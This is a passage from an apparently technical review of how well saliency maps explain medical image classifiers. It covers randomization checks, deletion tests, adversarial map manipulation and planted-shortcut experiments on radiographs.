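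They also worked out why untrained networks produce sensible-looking maps. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. Across a uniform patch, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are. They suspect something similar happens in deeper networks.

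If a method's maps never change when a network's weights are randomized, they cannot show what the network has learned. But a method can pass this test and still produce wrong maps. The first section described two networks with identical Grad-CAM maps, and the map was wrong for the network that used only the marker. Randomizing the weights would change both maps, so Grad-CAM would pass the test on both networks.

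### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a test's result depends on the images as much as on the method. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond mostly to it. If it does, its map will resemble a correct map of the trained network, which also highlights the digit, and a sound method will fail the test.

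Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With an untrained network, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both photographs. With the trained network, they highlighted only the espresso, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the network, but they doubt that the test can separate the methods people actually use. Their evidence is mostly example maps. Still, a small lesion surrounded by normal anatomy seems closer to their paired photographs than to a lone digit, so results from ordinary pictures may not hold in radiology.

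Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers score the test. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. It multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a second factor that measures how far their patterns vary together, with a small constant $c$:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

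If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero, so the second factor is close to zero. For noise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with the usual value of $c$, SSIM is about 0.005. A method that generated new random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, which may partly explain why plain gradient maps do so well.

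Randomizing a network from the top also leaves its lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to a patch of skin or sky, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the random weights above them, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer has equally many strong and weak activations, and every strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weak ones then have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the strong ones after randomization. Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed much the same.

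These arguments matter because the randomization test conflicts with other measures of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 most highlighted patches one after another in each of 1,000 photographs and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on randomization, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this measure. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization as a yes-or-no check and never to rank methods that pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the way experimenters draw the random weights affects the results, so even the yes-or-no answer can depend on the procedure.

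### Eight methods on chest radiographs

The fullest application of these tests to radiology is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020). They used two public collections of chest radiographs, one of 10,675 images, in some of which experts had outlined a pneumothorax, and one of 14,863 images with boxes around pneumonia. They trained two common network designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, on each collection and judged eight saliency methods on localization, sensitivity to randomization, repeatability and reproducibility.

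The localization test used the map's value at each pixel as a score for disease. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. Both depend on the cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes them over all cut-offs, so nobody has to choose one. An uninformative map has an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of the image that is diseased, which is small for a pneumothorax.

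On pneumothorax, the AUPRC ranged from 0.024 for smoothed Integrated Gradients to 0.224 for XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights regions instead of single pixels. A U-Net, a network trained on the outlines to mark the disease directly, reached 0.404.

The most telling comparison was with a baseline that used neither the network nor the patient's image. Arun and colleagues averaged all the expert outlines from the training and validation images into a single picture and used it as the "map" for every test patient. This average scored an AUPRC of 0.142. Four of the eight saliency methods did significantly worse, three did about equally well, and only XRAI did better. On pneumonia, the average of the expert boxes scored 0.465, better than every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. A detection network scored 0.596. A saliency method that scored 0.4 on pneumonia would therefore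 do worse than a picture that is the same for every patient.

For the randomization test, they set the pass mark at the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps of different radiographs, all from the trained network. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its maps at least as much, on average, as switching to another radiograph did.

Repeatability is how similar the maps of the same image are when they come from two networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. Reproducibility is how similar they are when the two networks have different designs. For both, the lower of two pass marks was an SSIM of 0.5. The table gives each method's results for pneumothorax, then pneumonia.

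| Method | Beats the average of expert regions | Randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Integrated Gradients | no / no | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | no / no | fail / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
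| Grad-CAM | no / no | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / pass |
| XRAI | yes / yes | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | no / no | pass / pass | fail / pass | fail / fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | pass / pass | pass / pass | fail / pass |

Guided Backpropagation passed twice here after failing on photographs, and plain gradients failed on pneumothorax after passing on photographs. The results may differ because the images differ, as Yona and Greenfeld would expect, or because the pass mark differs. Arun and colleagues also adjust the pass mark to each method. Any two images of static have a very low SSIM, so the threshold for static would be equally low and it could no longer pass easily. This answers part of Binder and colleagues' objection, but it also makes passing harder for some methods than for others.

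XRAI located disease best but failed the randomization test on both collections. The trained weights still influence its maps somewhat, though less than changing the radiograph does. In Arun and colleagues' own figures, XRAI maps from the trained network located disease significantly better than those from the random network, so their description of the maps as invariant to the trained weights is a little too strong. For pneumonia, however, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients maps from the random network located the disease better than those from the trained one.

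XRAI also had the best repeatability, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the worst, at 0.176 and 0.270. High repeatability is not necessarily a strength. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because its output depends only on the image. XRAI was highly repeatable but failed randomization testing, which suggests that its maps also depend a good deal on the image.

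Low repeatability is just as hard to interpret. Two networks with the same accuracy may use different evidence, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the maps to agree and call agreement an ideal trait. The instability matters to an overseer whatever its cause, because reassuring maps from one training run may not apply to the next. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that on CheXpert, the overlap between maps and experts' regions varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

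### The same tests on arms and hands

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the four criteria to upper-limb radiographs with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Three musculoskeletal radiologists drew the reference boxes. The AUPRC of the six methods ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, against an average of 0.816 for the radiologists. The IoU was 0.427 to 0.551 between maps from repeated training runs and 0.250 to 0.502 between maps from different network designs. The radiologists' average IoU was 0.613. No method met all four criteria, as in the chest study.

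Five of the six methods passed the randomization test, and only smoothed Integrated Gradients failed. The five included XRAI and Integrated Gradients, which had failed it on both chest collections.

The team's earlier conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), reports different results for the same six methods on the same public dataset. In the abstract, only plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients passed. Grad-CAM failed in the abstract but passed in the article, while smoothed Integrated Gradients did the reverse. The abstract also called the maps' localization reasonable, based on AUROCs between 0.755 and 0.863. AUROC is a lenient measure when most pixels are healthy, because correctly leaving that large area dark raises a map's score. Saying that a method "passed the sanity check" therefore means little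 without the dataset, the similarity measure and the pass mark.

### Deletion and insertion

Perturbation tests change the image and leave the network intact. In a deletion test, the experimenter hides the most highlighted part of the image first, then the next most highlighted, and so on, recording the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first, so with a faithful map confidence should rise early. Each test's score is the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score is better for deletion and a higher score is better for insertion.

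For example, a network might be 90% confident about an image divided into four patches. If the map ranks the decisive patch first, confidence might go from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 as the test removes the patches in ranked order, and the area under the curve is 0.30. If the map ranks that patch last, confidence might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and the area is 0.75.

Unlike randomization, deletion can distinguish the two networks with identical Grad-CAM maps, which both peak at the lesion. If hiding the lesion sets its activation to zero, the first network's score falls from 7 to 1, while the score of the second, which uses only the marker, stays at 4.

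As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, because a black square is itself unusual in a breast scan. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the image, and attention masking, which removes the patches from the transformer's calculations so nothing has to replace them. The table shows the deletion scores for four of the saliency methods and for a random order of patches.

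| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, every method scored within 0.01 of deleting patches in random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The black patches were ten standard deviations darker than the average pixel, far darker than anything in the scans. A few of them probably disrupt the network wherever they fall, which would explain why the order hardly matters. Attention masking disrupts the network less. With it, the model's confidence stayed high much longer under random deletion, and the gap between a random order and the best methods widened to 0.176.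 Someone who used only black masking might have concluded that none of these maps was faithful.

The order of the leading methods also changed. Gradient attention rollout was marginally ahead under black masking, Grad-CAM led under white and darkest-value masking, and they tied under attention masking. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of deletions, gradient attention rollout led again. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, and the same two methods were the top two under all four kinds of masking. The choice of masking seems to affect the size of a method's advantage over chance much more than it affects which methods perform best.

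Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from making a map for a specific class, whereas attention maps are the same for every class. When the team averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes to make the comparison fair, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention.

Grad-CAM outperformed HiResCAM under every kind of masking. This is puzzling because HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and so avoids the averaging that distorted Grad-CAM's map in the worked example. Averaging may do little harm in this network, or deletion may favour Grad-CAM's more diffuse maps. The network also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the results may not apply to more accurate classifiers.

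Attention masking works only for transformers. For convolutional networks, researchers can blur patches of the image, as Binder and colleagues did, which removes texture but keeps the general brightness. Hooker and colleagues instead removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network on the altered images, so that the gaps were no longer unfamiliar. Several saliency methods then did about as well as random rankings of the pixels. But the retrained network may use different evidence from the original network, which the maps were supposed to explain.

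### Better localization without better faithfulness

In the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the training term that rewards consistent maps compares the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan with the original scan's map after that map has been flipped or cropped in the same way. It rewards the network when these two maps match each other more closely than they match the maps of other scans. The training does not use the experts' tumour outlines.

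This training raised the hit rate from 27.24% to 36.02% and the share of the map's total heat inside the tumour from 11.17% to 18.01%. Among the faithfulness measures, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the score on a test that removes whole regions of similar pixels stayed at 0.57. The insertion and deletion changes are no larger than the variation between the five cross-validation folds, so faithfulness may not have changed. The comparison also involves two different networks. If one network's confidence falls more slowly as the image is damaged, its deletion score is worse even if its maps are just as good.

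The scores for individual tumour types suggest that this kind of effect is large. The original network scored 0.69 on deletion and 0.96 on insertion for meningiomas, but only 0.07 and 0.43 for pituitary tumours. Its confidence in "meningioma" was therefore high on half-hidden images whichever parts were missing, while its confidence in "pituitary" was low. The network plausibly tends to classify any badly damaged scan as a meningioma, in which case the scores partly reflect that tendency rather than the maps. Comparing them with scores from deleting parts of the image in random order, as Poolpol and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

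This does not explain the results for pituitary tumours. The maps' peaks usually missed these tumours, yet hiding the highlighted areas made the network's confidence collapse almost at once. The network may have used the tumours' surroundings. Anatomy and the choice of slice can help predict tumour type in this dataset, and the pituitary gland sits in a distinctive place at the base of the brain. Alternatively, hiding almost any part of the image might have had the same effect. Akter and colleagues draw no conclusion about which features the network used.

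A deletion score that beats a random order is fairly direct evidence that the highlighted regions matter to the network's output under that kind of masking. It isn't evidence that those regions contain disease, because a map that correctly highlighted a text marker the network used would also score well. A bad score is more ambiguous because the map may be wrong, masking any region may have disrupted the network, or the network may have had two cues that were each sufficient, such as a lesion and a marker, and stayed confident when only one was removed.

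### Altering the map without altering the prediction

The tests so far use ordinary images or crudely damaged ones. Others look for changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, that change the map or the prediction without changing the other. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, did this on CheXpert with seven saliency methods and two network designs. They reasoned that a trustworthy map should change when the prediction changes, and only then.

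They first tried to move the map without changing the prediction. They used an optimization procedure to slightly adjust the pixels of each radiograph until the map approached a preselected target, a square in the top right corner. This worked for every saliency method. The networks' AUROC stayed at 0.88, while the maps' average similarity to the target reached 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the others.

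They then altered images to change the prediction while keeping the map nearly the same. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis (a collapsed lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%. Over the whole test set, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, so the networks almost always ranked healthy images above diseased ones, but the maps kept an average SSIM of at least 0.76 with the originals. These maps could still be right, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but often not whether it counts for or against a diagnosis, and the altered pixels may have turned evidence for atelectasis into evidence against it in the same place. Even so, an overseer looking at the map would see no sign that anything had changed.

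Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internals. They used three networks of their own to prepare the altered radiographs, then ran the images through the prototype. Its AUROC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity between its maps and the originals stayed above 0.88. An attacker therefore does not need the product's weights, although the attack is far weaker without them.

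After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 pairs of original and altered radiographs. The one with 15 years of experience was right on 44.8% of pairs and the one with 2 years on 23.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the senior radiologist did no better than chance, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to experience. The junior radiologist's score is too far below chance to be bad luck. Either the readers could decline to answer, or the junior one noticed some difference and consistently took the original for the altered image.

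An optimized attack tests the worst case, so its success is little evidence of how often maps mislead on unaltered hospital images. Such attacks matter most where someone has a motive to deceive. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues note that an attacker could mislead an auditor by making a model appear to rely on clinically valid features when it relies on irrelevant ones. They attacked ten saliency methods on eight networks and three medical datasets, altering images to lower the importance of the most highlighted pixels while keeping the predicted class. The maps were often unstable even when the changes were imperceptible, though some methods were clearly more robust than others.

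They also tested the methods under speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, which can degrade an image without an attacker. No method did best overall. Some kept their highlights in roughly the same place, while others better preserved the values of individual pixels. Only the position matters to a clinician who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy, but a method that keeps its highlights in place through compression and noise may still mark something the network did not use.

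## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

A deletion test can show that a highlighted region matters to a network, but with hospital images nobody knows beforehand what a correct map should highlight. A network that grades arthritis may use the joint, signs of the patient's age, a marker on the film or all three. Experimenters can remove much of this uncertainty by planting a shortcut. They add a cue, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class, train a network and check that it relies on the cue. A faithful map of an image with the cue should then highlight it.

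The check is necessary because a network may ignore a cue that it could have used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance by adding the cue to new images and counting the predictions that change. Write $f(x)$ for the class the network predicts for image $x$, $x^{+}$ for the same image with the cue added, and $j$ for the class that carried the cue in training. The network's score is

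$$P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 100 untagged hand radiographs to age groups other than "pre-puberty", the group whose training images carried the tag. If it reassigns 90 of them to "pre-puberty" when the experimenter pastes the tag on, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. A high score means that the cue can override the other evidence in an image, but the network may still use the anatomy when the cue is absent.

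### A tag, a stripe and a blur

This team, which includes several members of the team that devised the randomization test, planted three cues: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They trained networks on 12,282 hand radiographs to sort children into five age groups, and on 5,778 knee radiographs to grade arthritis from 0 to 4. A third task was to tell ten dog breeds apart. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

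All three measures use SSIM, the image similarity index from the randomization tests. The first, known spurious signal detection, applies to a network that relies on the tag. It compares the network's saliency map of a tagged image with an ideal map that shows only the tag. A high value means the saliency map highlights the tag.

The "cause for concern" measure uses images without the cue. It measures how similar the maps of a network that relies on the cue are to a normal network's maps of the same images. A high value is bad because a user who has seen only clean images would find nothing in the maps to suggest that the network relies on the cue.

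The false alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because it means the map of a network that ignores the tag resembles the map of one that relies on it. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map. Adebayo and colleagues read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their figures for bone age.

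| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
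| False alarm, against tag-only map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps found the tag when it was in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for the stripe. The maps failed on the blur. However, an appendix contains another set of values, with labels that suggest the same comparison, in which agreement for the blur is 0.49 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets, so their result for the blur is less certain than their result for the tag.

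The maps also highlighted tags that the network did not use. On bone age, the normal networks' maps matched the tag-only picture almost as well as the reliant networks' maps (with plain gradients, 0.56 against 0.65). On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched it better when the network did not rely on the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). SSIM may exaggerate these similarities, since it scores two maps as more alike when both are mostly dark. Even so, nobody could have safely concluded from a highlighted tag that the network used it.

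A tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps tend to show edges even for untrained networks. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

Attention maps may have the same problem with text that nobody planted. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. One of its 144 attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, focused on the top-left corner in 62% of 200 chest radiographs, apparently because of the text there. They then disabled the same head in a version trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and for 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

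Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so removing a few heads makes no difference. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the diagnosis did not depend on the text. Painting out the text and counting how many predictions change would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The "cause for concern" scores

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps give no sign of an unknown tag. By their own definition, the scores for three of the four methods suggest the opposite. These scores, 0.35 to 0.39, count as weak similarity, so the reliant and normal networks produced rather different maps of the same untagged hands. Only the score for Guided Backpropagation, 0.75, fits their conclusion. The scores for the blur are lower still. Taken literally, this would mean that maps of clean images give more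 warning of a blur than of a tag.

However, the low scores do not show that an overseer could detect the shortcut from the maps. Two networks can produce dissimilar maps just because they started from different random weights, as SmoothGrad's low scores in Arun and colleagues' repeatability test showed. To interpret the score of 0.39, we would need the same measure for pairs of normal networks, which the published tables do not include. An overseer also has only one network to inspect, so they cannot compare its map of an untagged hand with the map a normal network would have produced.

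The conclusion about unknown cues may therefore be right, but the evidence for it has to come from people using the maps.

### Users who did and did not know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 200 non-clinicians judged the dog-breed classifier, not a medical one. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals and told the rest (the "blinded" group) nothing about them. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

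Some saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw no explanation. Others saw the results of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "striped", that the user defines with example images. Others saw the training images that had most affected a prediction, identified using influence functions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, blinded | Reliant model, warned |
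|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without a warning. This was one point lower than the rating from people without explanations, so the maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the model.

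One-point differences may not mean much here, because among people who had a warning but no explanation, the median was higher for the reliant model than for the normal one, which makes no sense as a judgement of the models. Radiologists might do better than these participants, since they know what a hand radiograph should show and may find a highlighted tag more suspicious. But they could equally be so used to tags that they overlook them.

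### Information in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three SSIM measures are "extremely difficult to interpret". To demonstrate this, they drew artificial heatmaps for two imaginary models, one reliant and one normal. Perfect maps scored 1.000 on known signal detection, and pure noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, both scored about 0.99.

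These scores for noise are surprising because the SSIM between two noisy images is usually close to zero. The constant $c$ in the SSIM formula is a likely reason. If the values in both maps are tiny compared with $c$, then $c$ dominates the fraction and any two maps score close to 1. Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.00023 between two random images, so noise would probably not have scored well in their experiment. Cardozo and colleagues' demonstration therefore doesn't overturn those figures, but it shows that an SSIM value means little without a noise baseline from the same set-up.

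Their own method replaces the human user with a second classifier, which learns to tell whether a map came from a model that relies on the planted cue or from a normal one. For each cue, they trained 100 models of each kind on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. Guessing would be right half the time. With Integrated Gradients maps of flat shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. With maps of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98.7% of the time for every cue.

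On the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well on images that had no cue and belonged to a class the cue had never marked. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. Maps of clean images can evidently contain traces of a shortcut, which is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' low cause-for-concern scores.

However, the classifier could detect those traces only by using maps from 140 models that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately trained with or without the same cue. Anyone building such a collection must already know the cue. The experiment also used toy images, and it has yet to be tested whether the traces would survive in radiographs, which vary far more from one image to another.

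### Varying how often the cue appears

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) judge some methods more favourably in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks on CheXpert radiographs to detect an enlarged heart and added a cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images, leaving the negative ones untouched. The cue was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted band that hid the lower part of the image. The test images carried the cue in the same proportion as the training images. As the proportion rose, the networks came to rely on the cue and their AUROC increased, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

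The study compared five explanation methods on the same standard network: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which alters an image until the prediction changes. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Attri-Net first generates a map for each disease, then makes its prediction from the map with a simple logistic regression, so the map is part of the calculation.

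The main measure is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring 10%. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8. The measure doesn't penalize highlights elsewhere, because the network may also use the heart. A second measure is the correlation between the map of an image with the cue and the map of the same image without it, which should be low if the cue changes the prediction.

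SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding tags, probably because a tag fits inside one of the patches that SHAP hides, but it did poorly on the thin vertical lines. Attri-Net had the most balanced results across the three cues. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the cue, so when it highlighted a tag, that was weak evidence that the network had learned to use the tag.

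The comparison with 0% is imperfect. Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction flipped when they added the cue, to be sure that the cue had an effect. They applied this rule at every proportion, including 0%, where they expected an ideal map to give the cue no importance. But if adding a tag flips a prediction, the tag influenced that prediction even if the network never saw one in training, and a faithful map should show some of that influence. Most such images at 0% were probably borderline cases that a small change could flip, so Guided Backpropagation should still have scored lower on them than on images from a network trained to rely on the tag.

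The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues call SHAP and Attri-Net suitable for finding false reliance on spurious signals, while Adebayo and colleagues call post hoc explanations ineffective for unknown ones. But Adebayo and colleagues tested neither SHAP nor Attri-Net, and Sun and colleagues knew where each cue was and scored the maps at that spot. Sun and colleagues plan experiments with people, which would show whether someone without that knowledge notices the highlighted tag.

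Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, adapted the design to microscope slides of lymph nodes. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into tiles, and the network learns an attention weight for each tile. The researchers added text, blur or a red pen line to tiles of cancerous slides only. They then checked whether the tiles with the top 20% of attention weights included more altered ones than chance would predict. The attention maps generally highlighted the altered tiles, but how well they did so varied with the type and number of alterations. The test is easy to pass, because if half the tiles on a slide carry pen marks, a map needs only 51% of its top tiles to be marked.

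### Cues that affect the whole image

Tags and pen marks appear in a specific part of an image, but a shortcut may also be spread across the whole image. *Mask of Truth* points out that SHAP explains individual outputs and may miss a global cue, such as the noise typical of one scanner.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted cues of this kind by choosing which images to include rather than by altering them. For an enlarged heart, they took 90% of the positive training images from one hospital collection and 10% from another, then reversed the proportions in the test set, so a network that had learned to recognize the collection would do badly. The AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when both collections contributed equally. For pneumonia, the cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient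 from front to back or from back to front. The AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.20, far worse than chance, as one would expect if the network relied on the view, whose link with the disease was reversed in the test set.

The researchers then tried several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside a marked region. This region was the centre of the image for the heart task and the boxes drawn by an expert for pneumonia. If saliency maps can diagnose shortcuts, networks that do better on the reversed test set should also have maps that overlap more with the marked region.

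This held for a toy task with drawn crosses and a box in the corner, but not reliably for radiographs. On pneumonia, one training method raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the IoU between the plain gradient maps and the experts' boxes fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Another method, which directly penalizes gradients outside the boxes, produced the best maps, with an IoU of 0.17. Its AUROC was only 0.49, no better than guessing, so an overseer who chose between these two networks by their maps would have picked the worse classifier.

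The maps may still have been faithful. The direction of the beam affects the whole image, including the lungs, so a network could detect the view from pixels inside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods cannot remove a cue within the marked region, and that they used small samples and large shifts. Their results count against inferring that a model is sound because its map highlights the right anatomy.

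Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, try to detect such diffuse cues by pooling maps over a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on the same task with data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute from the images.

For each network, OSCAR divides every map into the same regions and ranks them by their average heat. The median rank of each region across all test images gives the network a single profile. OSCAR then asks whether the tested network's profile resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network can account for. Write $R_T$, $R_S$ and $R_B$ for the profiles of the tested network, the sex predictor and the balanced network. OSCAR predicts $R_T$ and $R_S$ from $R_B$ by linear regression and correlates what is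 left over:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(R_T - \hat{R}_T(R_B),\; R_S - \hat{R}_S(R_B)\big)$$

Achara and colleagues planted the shortcut by selecting 10,000 CheXpert radiographs. In all but 50, patients with fluid around the lung were women and those without it were men. People cannot reliably tell sex from such cues in a radiograph, but a network could do so with 92% accuracy. The correlation $\rho$ was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. Across all their datasets, including brain MRI and photographs of faces, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. On the radiographs, it fell towards zero as they rebalanced the training data, so it appears to reflect how much the network relied on sex.

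Achara and colleagues also used a simpler measure, testing how well sex could be predicted from each network's internal features. It barely distinguished the two networks, with an AUROC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. The balanced network relied on sex much less, which shows that a network can contain information about sex without basing its diagnosis on it.

OSCAR extends saliency maps to cues that no reader could recognize in a single image. But someone must still suspect the attribute, label it for every image and train two more networks. With those labels, an overseer can also compare accuracy between groups directly, which was enough to expose the fault in this experiment. On a balanced test set, one biased network classified only 26% of the worst-affected group correctly.

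OSCAR also indicates where the cue lies, but this was of limited use on radiographs. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the regions it identified, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 26% to 30% with one network design and fell from 35% to 33% with the other. On photographs of faces, where the cue was more localized, the same correction raised the worst-affected group's accuracy from 21% to 75% with the first design.

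### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

Nearly all the successes in these experiments were confirmations that a model relied on a cue the experimenters already knew about. They had images that contained the cue and scored the map where the cue was. Adebayo and colleagues likewise recommend that practitioners who want to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue make maps of images that contain it, for the class that the cue predicts.

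But someone who knows the cue can test for reliance more directly, by adding the tag to images without it, or removing it from images that have it, and counting how many predictions change. The experimenters used this test to establish reliance. It measures the effect on the output without needing a saliency method. Convincingly adding or removing a finding is harder than pasting a tag onto a film. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a generative model that modifies chest X-rays to find such shortcuts.

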